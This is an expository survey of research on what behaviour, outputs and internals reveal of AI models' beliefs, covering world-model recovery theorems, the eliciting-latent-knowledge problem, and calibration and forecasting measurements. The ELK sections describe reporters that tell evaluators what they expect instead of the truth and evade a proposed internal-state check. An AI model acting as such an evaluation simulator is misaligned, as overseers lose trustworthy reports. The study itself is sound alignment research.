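Sometimes the evaluator and the model each have information the other lacks. Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who has examined a patient and a model that has processed the records. One puts the risk of sepsis at 10% and the other at 95%, and they take turns revising their figures until they settle on 65%. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that ideal Bayesians who start from the same prior can't knowingly keep disagreeing. Doctors and models aren't ideal Bayesians, so Collina and colleagues require only that each party's forecasts be calibrated relative to the other's previous forecast, that is, E[Y | S, G] = S with the other party's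 last figure as G. Under this condition, whenever a revised forecast differs substantially from the one before it, the average squared error falls substantially. Since that error can't fall below zero, on most days the two must come close to agreement after a few rounds.

The doctor and the model may still agree on a useless forecast. Suppose the doctor sees one fair coin and the model sees another, and the patient is ill exactly when the coins differ. Each party's best forecast is 50%, whatever its own coin shows. Both forecasts are calibrated, they agree from the start, and neither party has a reason to revise. Together the two have enough information to diagnose every patient, but they can use it only if one of them reveals its coin.

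## Proofs about what behaviour can reveal of a model's beliefs

In the example of the two coins, the doctor would have to trust the model's report about its coin. An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on trust might try to infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour. Researchers have proved that behaviour reveals a great deal about beliefs under some conditions and very little under others.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

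If an agent does well in enough different situations, its behaviour must encode an accurate "world model". Here the term means a set of probabilities from which someone could work out what follows from what. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for several things, including video generators, learned simulators and models that predict how an environment changes.

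In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes the same kind of decision under many conditions. Suppose it forecasts either "rain" or "no rain" and earns a point for being right. The chance of rain is 30%, so it forecasts "no rain". We then tell it that, with probability q, a plane will seed the clouds and make rain certain. The chance of rain is now q + 0.3(1 − q), which passes 50% when q passes 2/7, or about 29%. An agent that always makes the better forecast will switch to "rain" at that point, and an evaluator can calculate the original 30% from the value of q at which it switches.

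The same method distinguishes causes from signs. A low barometer reading usually goes with rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. If the agent still forecasts accurately when we tell it that someone has pushed the needle, its behaviour must reflect the difference between a cause and a sign.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all tasks of this kind, an evaluator can recover every variable that affects the agent's reward, along with the causal links between those variables and their probabilities. They assume that the evaluator knows what the agent is rewarded for, that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as a forecast doesn't affect the weather, and that no single decision rule is best in all conditions. Their most demanding assumption is that the agent does well under a very wide range of changes to any of the variables. If the agent falls slightly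 short of the best possible score, the errors in the recovered causal model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the evaluator may miss weak causal links.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the agent's goals instead of its conditions. Their agent moves through an environment with finitely many states, always sees which state it is in, and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the evaluator wants to recover these probabilities.

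Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. An evaluator gives the robot a goal it can meet either by turning left and then having the door open at most r times in ten pushes, or by turning right and then having it open more than r times. When r is 6, the robot should turn right, because the chance of more than six openings is 65%. When r is 7, it should turn left, because the chance of at most seven is 62%. An ideal robot would switch from right to left between r = 6 and r = 7 only if the door's true probability of opening were between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow this range.

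For agents that aren't ideal, Richens and colleagues prove that the recovered probability P̂ differs from the true probability P by at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Here n is the greatest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate, meaning its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. For the door, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068. The limit would be the same for a much worse robot, with δ = 0.9, if it could handle goals of 901 steps. The limit is less useful for rare events. If the door opened only once in a thousand pushes, the first robot's error could be almost five times the true probability.

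Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned any of this, because even perfect behaviour on such goals places no limits on the probabilities. They also tested the method on agents trained in small random environments with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

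Language models don't fit these assumptions well, since they observe only part of their environment and sample their words from a probability distribution. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with these properties and to less general agents.

### Whether the recovered model is a belief

These theorems recover the true probabilities rather than the agent's beliefs about them, and the two coincide only because the agent is assumed to be good at its task. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they don't prove that the agent uses the world model, for example to plan, or prove anything deeper about what it knows.

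If Block's look-up table contained the right action for every goal and history, an evaluator could use the method above to recover an accurate world model from it, even though nothing in the table needs to represent the door. A representationalist would therefore not count the recovered model as a belief on this evidence alone.

Richens and colleagues also give a version of the theorem that comes closer to belief. Suppose the agent has a world model, which may be false, and acts nearly as well as possible according to that model. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model instead of the true probabilities. A robot that wrongly treated the door as opening half the time would switch at a different value of r. But this version assumes that the agent has a world model, which is what the original theorem was meant to prove.

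Behaviour can also reveal less than the agent has learned. A robot with an accurate model of the door might plan badly and fail at goals with many steps, so its choices would reveal little about the model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that reading the robot's activations might work in that case. But their own method works even when a developer keeps the weights private, and it needs no examples labelled with the right answer.

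### Two internal models that fit the same behaviour

Evaluators can rarely watch an AI under every condition they care about. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what evaluators can infer from the conditions they have seen. They assume the AI acts as if it were consulting an internal model of causes and effects, and define a belief as a probabilistic statement derived from that model, such as "treatment A will cure this patient with probability 0.8". The internal model only has to fit the AI's behaviour, so the definition is close to interpretationism. They also assume the AI is "grounded", meaning its internal model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where evaluators have observed it.

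The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, called A and B here, and tries to cure as many patients as possible. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can observe directly. The AI will then treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. The table shows which treatments cure each type.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Cured in training by | With the second drug, under internal model 1 | With the second drug, under internal model 2 |
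| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | good | A | A | A |
| 2 | poor | A | neither | B |
| 3 | poor | B | A | B |
| 4 | good | both | both | both |
| 5 | poor | neither | A | B |
| Cure rates | | A 60%, B 40% | A 80%, B 20% | A 40%, B 80% |

Both internal models match everything that happened in training, and both favour treatment A there. They disagree about types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen those patients with good blood pressure. With the second drug, an AI with model 1 would choose A and an AI with model 2 would choose B. No amount of data from the original patients could show which model the AI has.

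The evaluator can still put limits on the AI's preference. Types 1 and 4 already have good blood pressure, and among them A cures one more type than B, which contributes 20 percentage points to A's lead across all patients. The other three types make up 60% of patients and could add or subtract up to 60 points. So the AI must believe that A's lead with the second drug is between −40 and +80 points. If only 10% of patients had poor blood pressure and the rest still contributed 20 points to A's lead, the range would be 10 to 30 points, and the evaluator could be sure that the AI would choose A.

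Bellot and colleagues prove general versions of these limits. Observing the AI in more environments narrows them, and allowing for errors in its internal model widens them. In the example, an error of up to 0.1 in the AI's probabilities widens the range to −55 to +88 points. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not what, its past behaviour does not rule out any decision. Behaviour also cannot show whether an AI considers its own decisions fair, if fairness means that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

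These limits don't contradict the recovery theorems, which assume the evaluator can observe far more. If we could watch the medical AI treat patients who take the second drug, its choice would rule out one of the two models. But evaluators often want to know what an AI believes because letting it act to find out would be dangerous.

### Asking the model

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes why asking a trained model what it knows may not help. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the predicted video would look fine although the diamond was gone. To predict the video correctly, the predictor seemingly has to "know" about the tampering. The problem of eliciting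 latent knowledge, or ELK, is how to train a model to report such facts.

A natural approach is to train a second part, the reporter, on simple cases in which people can tell what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The "human simulator" gives the answer it predicts a person would reach from the video. Both answer every training question correctly, so they get the same training score. When a plan fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

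### Truthful and honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which show variables as points and causal influences as arrows, with separate symbols for an agent's decisions and its reward. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent can observe that variable when it decides. Developers can't reward an answer for matching something they don't observe, so a diagram of their training has no arrow from a hidden fact to the reward.

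An answer is *truthful* if it matches the facts. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. If Y is the variable in question, the answer y is honest when, for every other possible value y′,

Pr_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | what the agent observes),

where Pr_A stands for the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken signal gives an honest but untruthful decision. So does a referee who wrongly thinks that the linesmen have been bribed and overrules a correct signal. The first lacks information, while the second has a bad model of the situation. In the other direction, an agent that considers a program broken and answers "correct" is dishonest even if the program happens to work.

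This definition covers the agent's best guess but not its confidence. Whether the agent's credence that a program works is 0.51 or 0.99, its honest answer is "correct". Friedl and colleagues chose this definition because language models mostly assert plain facts.

Honesty and truthfulness are equivalent for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the answer to the question. The proof uses Richens and Everitt's theorem that such an agent must have a nearly accurate model of the world, which makes its best guess true. Developers might therefore hope to get honest agents by rewarding true answers.

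### When the evaluator's verdict sets the reward

Suppose developers train an agent to label programs "correct" or "incorrect", and reward it when its label matches an engineer's verdict. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that always gives the verdict it expects the evaluator to give an "evaluation simulator". This is the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be a person.

Theorem 5.1 covers training in which the engineer makes learnable mistakes, meaning that, given what the agent observes, the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the engineer judges 980 of 1,000 programs correctly but always approves the 20 that contain a certain timing fault. An honest agent that spots the fault matches 980 verdicts, while an evaluation simulator matches all 1,000. Theorem 5.1 implies that every "robustly capable" agent is dishonest in this case. If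 the engineer instead misjudged 20 programs at random, the agent couldn't predict which ones, and answering honestly would remain its best policy.

The result depends heavily on the definition of "robustly capable", which requires an agent to get the highest possible reward for agreeing with the engineer. An honest agent doesn't qualify because it loses 20 points out of 1,000. Actual training seldom reaches the maximum, so it might well stop at an honest agent that gets 98% of the reward. Theorem 5.1 does show that training pushes agents away from honesty wherever the evaluator errs predictably, and that more thorough training would push harder.

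Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the training data contains no mistakes. The developers drop the 20 faulty programs that the engineer misjudges and train only on the 980 that the engineer judges correctly. Later they use the agent on programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. The agent's goal could be to give the most probable answer or to give the engineer's verdict. On the 980 programs the same behaviour is best for both goals, so an agent pursuing either gets full marks. On the later programs the best behaviour differs, and the evaluation simulator, which gives the engineer's verdict, labels broken code "correct". If the training method does not favour any one of the agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the simulator.

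### How far the impossibility result reaches

Training *may* therefore produce an evaluation simulator, but the theorem doesn't give a probability. It would still hold if training produced honest agents 99 times in 100.

Friedl and colleagues call a training method "indifferent" between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. If a method is indifferent in this sense, it follows almost immediately that the developers can't be certain of getting the honest agent. The proof's main contribution is to show that they can't tell the two agents apart by their training scores, however accurate the engineer's verdicts are.

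But training scores alone don't determine which agent emerges. A training algorithm may tend to find simple solutions before complicated ones. If honest answering were simpler than simulating an engineer, such an algorithm might reliably produce honest agents, even though the scores alone would not favour them. According to the paper's abstract, no training strategy based only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. This claim goes further than Theorem 5.2, since it also requires all such strategies to be indifferent, which the paper assumes without proof. Nobody has shown whether the tendency towards simple solutions favours honest answering or simulation. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways of tilting training towards the direct translator and found a possible failure for each.

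Developers could also try to make the two agents score differently by training on programs where they have planted flaws that the engineer misses. Christiano and colleagues discuss the equivalent for the vault, where an operator who knows how they tampered with the camera labels the video instead of an observer who might be fooled. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer will sometimes get this wrong. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred will get it right, and will fail only when the AI exploits physics that no person understands. Better labels therefore replace one simulator with a better-informed one. This still has practical value, because the new simulator reports every kind of tampering that people could have discovered.

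The theorem also assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. In the vault example, the owner might have a variable for the diamond's location, such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag", while the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. Translating between these is easy, since one can find the diamond's location by searching the points. Christiano and colleagues worry about a predictor whose variables have no such relation to diamonds or robbers, a problem they call *ontology mismatch*.

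Dropping the assumption that everyone shares the same variables would hardly help the developers, who can't guarantee honesty even with it. The definition of honesty would also no longer work. If nothing in the agent's model corresponds to "the diamond is in the vault", the agent has no most probable value to report, so we can't call its answer honest or dishonest. Friedl and colleagues leave this case to later work.

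### Whether access to internals escapes the result

Theorem 5.2 covers training whose feedback depends on the agent's answers, and Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from inside the model only as future work. Such feedback could help, because an honest agent and an evaluation simulator that label the subtle programs differently must have different weights, even if they behaved identically in training. Anyone with a copy of the agent can see how it labels those programs. The labels don't show whether the agent "believes" them, but its activations might.

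Access to the activations isn't enough, though. The reporter in the vault already receives the predictor's internal calculations and can still become a human simulator, because nothing forces it to use them in the intended way. One suggested remedy was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could get around this. It could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without reporting what the predictor had worked out.

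A probe can also fail by detecting something that only correlates with the truth, as Herrmann and Levinstein warned. The engineer would approve exactly those of the 980 programs that work, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect either correctness or approval. To find out which, researchers would need to test it on programs where the two differ and whose correctness they can establish by other means. Otherwise, they would have to change the agent's representations of correctness and approval separately and see which change affects its further work on the code.

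## Experiments that measure confidence from a model's outputs

Researchers have four main ways of estimating a model's confidence from its outputs, and these can give very different figures for the same question.

### Four measures, one question

Suppose an evaluator asks a model which planet has the most known moons. The answer is Saturn, but Jupiter had more known moons for part of 2023, so the model's training text probably contains both answers.

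To measure *answer-token probability*, the evaluator labels the possible answers with letters, asks the model for the letter of the right one, and reads the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) favoured this format partly because it makes every option a single token. Without letters, "Saturn" and "It's Saturn" would split the probability even though they mean the same thing.

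The same paper describes *P(True)*. The evaluator has the model answer the question, shows it that answer in a new prompt, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "A".

*Verbalised confidence* is the figure the model gives when the evaluator asks how sure it is, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. For *sample agreement*, the evaluator asks the question many times, groups the replies by meaning, and takes the share of replies in the largest group. One model might produce these results:

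| Measure | What the evaluator does | Confidence in "Saturn" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer-token probability | Offers Jupiter, Saturn and Uranus as A, B and C, and reads the probability of "B" | 82% |
| P(True) | Shows the model the answer "Saturn" and reads the probability of "true" | 58% |
| Verbalised confidence | Asks for a percentage | 95% |
| Sample agreement | Draws 50 replies, of which 31 mean Saturn | 62% |

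The answer-token probability depends on which answers are listed. If the evaluator had offered Saturn, Mars and Venus, the model might have put 99% on Saturn, because its only serious rival would be missing. The probability can be a credence only if the list includes every answer the model considers plausible and the model does not favour particular letters. Kadavath and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the last option with "none of the above". This made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and their largest model chose the new option too rarely. Its good calibration on ordinary lists may therefore have come from comparing the listed answers with one another rather than judging whether each was true.

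P(True) judges one answer at a time, but the probabilities it gives to rival answers can total more than 100%. The same model might give 58% to Saturn and 51% to Jupiter. Treating P(True) as a credence assumes that it depends on the claim and not on how the prompt presents it. In the 2022 experiments, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, so the models could already separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, and the examples mainly brought the probabilities closer to how often the answers were right.

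Verbalised confidence requires the most assumptions. The model must have a degree of confidence, its output must depend on that degree, and it must use "95%" to mean what the reader takes it to mean. A model could instead write "95%" because people who answer astronomy questions tend to sound sure.

Sample agreement measures a model's credence only if the model gives each answer with a frequency that matches its confidence in it. People don't behave this way, since someone who is 62% sure the answer is Saturn will say "Saturn" every time. Agreement can also be low because a question has many correct answers. Kadavath and colleagues mention an example suggested by the researcher Owain Evans, in which the model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. There are 74 of them, so a model that knew them all might spread its replies so widely that no number made up more than a few per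 cent of the sample, though every reply was correct.

Each procedure also puts different text into the context window, so strictly speaking the table compares four instances. The differences in text would matter less if a model's credence about moons stayed the same from one prompt to the next, but that is one of the things the measurements are meant to test.

### What post-training does to calibration

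In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the probabilities given by T5, BART and GPT-2 were clearly not calibrated on question answering. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and larger models were better calibrated. Their models had up to 52 billion parameters, and most of them had been trained only to predict text.

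*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a chart from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 that compares the model's answer-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can have this effect even on a model whose credences are sensible. Suppose a model is 70% confident in B and earns a point for each right answer. Its best policy is to answer B every time, so training pushes the probability of "B" towards 100%. The answer-token probability then reflects which answer earns the most points on average and no longer shows the model's 70% confidence.

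Training on human preferences may distort the information about confidence in a model's outputs without destroying it. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. At that temperature, a split of 95% to 5% becomes roughly 76% to 24%. A single temperature could not have worked on all three tests if training had scrambled the order of the probabilities. But because the probabilities were corrected against the right answers, they no longer come purely from the model.

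Later studies differ on whether post-training generally harms calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense write that it does, even when it improves accuracy. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for the Qwen3 family, whose post-trained versions had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the base versions at every size, on all three measures it used. Both findings can be right for the models tested, because "post-training" covers many methods.

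The conversational format may explain part of the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that these models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when a user supplies the same answer. A small difference might be reasonable, because a model's having once answered "Saturn" is some evidence of how often it gives that answer. A large difference would mean that P(True) measures more than the model's credence in the claim.

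Most of the evidence on recent models concerns verbalised confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones, though larger models and more reasoning generally helped. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, but several did worse than someone who guesses at random and reports the matching confidence. With four options, that person would report 25% confidence every time and score 0.19, while a model that is right 70% of the time but always reports 100% confidence would get a worse score of 0.30.

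*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a large difference between two developers' models on research questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost every answer a confidence above 90%, averaging about 98%, but was right about 82% of the time. Its confidence hardly varies, so it gives a user little idea which answers are wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its confidence more. It was close to calibrated on the standard questions and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried, a result that rests on 118 answers.

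### Calibration over meanings

Multiple-choice results say little about free answers, where a model can express one claim in thousands of ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give sample agreement an exact definition for this case. Let p(z) be the probability that the model gives the reply z. The probability of a meaning k is

π(k) = the sum of p(z) over all replies z that mean k.

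The model's answer is the meaning with the largest π(k), and its *semantic confidence* is that value. A model is *semantically calibrated* if, among the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, its answer is right 70% of the time. To estimate π, the researchers drew 50 replies per question at temperature 1. They used a fixed rule to extract final answers from most of the mathematical replies, and another language model to group the rest by meaning.

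Nobody trains a model to have this property, so it is surprising that it appears at all. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it through the training loss, which is the average of −log p for the correct text. Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on many questions and gets only 60% of them right. Its loss from choosing between meanings is

−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696.

If the model lowered the probabilities of all the replies in its most probable group so that they added up to 60%, its loss would fall to 0.673. Training should find such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

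The model can make the adjustment only if it can estimate which answer its reply will give. It writes one token at a time, and "The" could begin either "The answer is Saturn" or "The answer is Jupiter". To reduce the total probability of Saturn replies, it has to change the probabilities from the first token onwards, which requires an estimate of how likely the reply is to give Saturn as the answer. This doesn't require information about whether Saturn is correct. This part of the explanation is a conjecture, supported by proofs of weaker claims, but the researchers tested its predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

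As predicted, nearly all base models, which have had only the initial training on text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate good responses were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between responses. This fits the theory, because imitation training uses the same loss as pretraining, while preference training uses a different one.

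Calibration also failed when models reasoned before answering mathematical questions. A model usually can't predict its answer until it has done the working, so it lacks the estimate that the mechanism depends on. Base models became underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the same answer and the others make scattered mistakes, semantic confidence is only 60%, even though the most common answer is almost always right.

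In a more direct test, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Models whose add-ons predicted this distribution more accurately were better calibrated. The test predicted calibration without requiring the evaluator to know the correct answers.

The theory covers questions that resemble the training text, and it predicts that a model's probabilities will reflect what that text tends to contain. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. If 70% of the relevant text gives the wrong planet as the answer, a model that matched the text would be confidently wrong. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but they listed the possible answers for the model, which may have made the true one easier to recognise.

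### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

A model can have calibrated probabilities and still write falsehoods in a confident tone. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when it was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. If a base model has never seen someone's birthday, it should spread its probability over the whole year to be calibrated. Any date it then samples will almost certainly be wrong, but will look just like one it had learned.

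Kalai and colleagues prove that some errors of this kind are unavoidable for a calibrated base model. For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but then it would no longer match the probabilities of its training text.

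Later training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. Under ordinary grading, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way.

They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth

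p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine points and the 30% guess is worth −6. An evaluator could then learn something about a model's confidence by seeing at which targets it stops answering.

The argument shows which policy gets the best score, but doesn't measure how strongly benchmarks have shaped any particular model. It also explains unwarranted answers better than inflated percentages, because a grader that checks only the final answer would give the same mark to "Saturn, and I am 30% sure" as to "Saturn, and I am 98% sure". The argument does weaken a common inference from a model's answer to its belief. If a model has learned to guess whenever it is unsure, answering "Saturn" doesn't show that it considers Saturn more likely than not.

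### Whether a model's words match its own uncertainty

Calibration compares a model's confidence with the facts. Researchers who study *faithful* expression compare the confidence a model's wording conveys with the confidence they attribute to the model itself, so a model can be faithful even if all its answers are wrong. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) stresses this difference from calibration.

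Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, split each response into separate claims. The response "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" contains two, and expresses the second less firmly. A judging model scores how decisive each claim sounds, from 0 to 1. The model's own confidence in a claim is the share of 20 further responses that agree with it. The faithfulness of a response with N claims is

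F = 1 − (1/N) × the sum of |decisiveness − confidence| over its claims.

If the two claims score 1.0 and 0.6 for decisiveness, and the further responses support them at rates of 1.0 and 0.3, F is 1 − (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.85. To compare models, the researchers average F so that every level of confidence counts equally.

One study tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without special instructions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and many models sounded almost fully certain even when their sampled answers conflicted. With the best instruction to express uncertainty for each model and set of questions, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. Longer instructions that encouraged models to reflect on their confidence helped further, improving scores by as much as 61%.

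*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts current leading models between 0.5 and 0.7, and interprets 0.5 as wording unrelated to confidence. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, but by the same formula a model that always sounds exactly half sure would score 0.75, because its wording would never be more than 0.5 away from its confidence. Scores of 0.6 or 0.7 are therefore weak evidence that a model's wording follows its uncertainty at all. The rank correlations between decisiveness and confidence that Liu and colleagues report are more informative. Across sets of questions and instructions, they were between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models.

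Better calibration does not guarantee more faithful wording. When Liu and colleagues applied two published methods for matching confidence to accuracy, faithfulness scores that had been above 0.5 fell below 0.3.

A hedge is informative only if the model uses it as readers do. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) tested this with 150 short stories. In one, a toy is in a red, green or blue box. If it isn't in the red box, it "may" be in the blue one. If it isn't in the red or green box, it "has to" be in the blue one. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters chose the right expression 51% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Four models with 70 to 72 billion parameters did so 80% to 95% of the time. Small models' hedges may therefore fail to convey uncertainty partly because the models misuse the words.

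Research on faithfulness also has to define a model's own uncertainty. Liu and colleagues use sample agreement, which is also measured from outputs. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared three ways of estimating a model's uncertainty in seven models that reason at length. The three estimates led to different assessments of faithfulness for the same passages of reasoning, and the paper suggests that the models may have no single uncertainty signal to express. Alternatively, they could have one that at least two of the estimates measure badly.

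### Forecasts of events that nobody knows yet

In all these experiments the evaluator already had the answers. When questions are about future events, the model can't have memorised the outcomes and the evaluator can't use hindsight to choose the questions.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known test of this kind. According to the research group Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, such as series of economic figures. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports that the superforecasters still led every model in October 2025, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081.

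By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy but do not show that accuracy is equal.

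The human forecasts are also old and fairly few. Superforecasters made them in 2024, and they cover 521 resolved database questions and only 57 resolved market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the AI systems answered entirely different questions, so the result depends on the adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

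Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs competitions between people and AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals individually finished ahead of every AI system. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professional team had won by 20 points.

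These scores mix calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) measured the two separately for AI agents that searched the web before forecasting, and found that the better models were generally ahead on both. According to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, Cassi's developers apply no correction to their system's probabilities and say that current models' forecasts are already broadly well calibrated.

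*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports a larger but less strict test, using 3,000 yes-or-no questions drawn from more than 600,000 that the prediction market Polymarket had already settled. The sample is large enough to compare different kinds of events, but the outcomes were public before the test, so a model might have read about some of them in training.

### From calibration to belief

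A good forecasting record is evidence that a system has information about the world. These systems give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, so something in them must distinguish the two before anyone knows the outcome. Calibration alone would not be evidence of such information, because a forecaster can be calibrated without understanding the events.

A calibration record doesn't show which figure is the model's credence. P(True) and sample agreement could both be calibrated across a thousand questions and still give 58% and 80% for the same answer, just as the model and the evaluator gave different but calibrated forecasts for the exam. An evaluator who wants accurate figures can choose the measure with the better Brier score. But that measure might only reflect how hard the question is for any model, which researchers can check by having one model predict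 whether another's answers are correct.

Poor calibration doesn't rule out credences either. When GPT-5.6-sol reports 98% and is right 82% of the time, its calibration record is consistent with three explanations. The model may have a credence of 98% and be overconfident, as people often are. It may have a credence of 82% but habitually report higher numbers, or it may have no credence at all.

Sometimes a calibrated probability comes from combining several outputs, and no single run of the model produced it. xAI's entry in ForecastBench made eight forecasts for each question and averaged them. If four were 40% and four were 80%, the system would report 60%, a figure that none of the runs gave. Cassi's system combined forecasts from different models and had a model reconsider the result when it was far from the market price. The final probability may be accurate, but it partly reflects the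 opinions of the people trading in that market. Sample agreement also produces a figure that no single run gave, since each reply to the question about moons only names a planet and the 62% comes from counting the replies.

Under Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, calibration helps show whether a state is accurate, but not whether the model uses it. A model that is 62% confident that the answer is Saturn should be more willing to look it up before printing it in a quiz than one that is 95% confident, but calibration scores don't measure this. A credence should also be consistent with the model's other credences. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how well this carries over to conditional ones, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market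 crash. A system could forecast elections and crashes very well and still give answers about the two together that contradict its separate forecasts.

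## Experiments that test whether a model's choices fit one degree of belief

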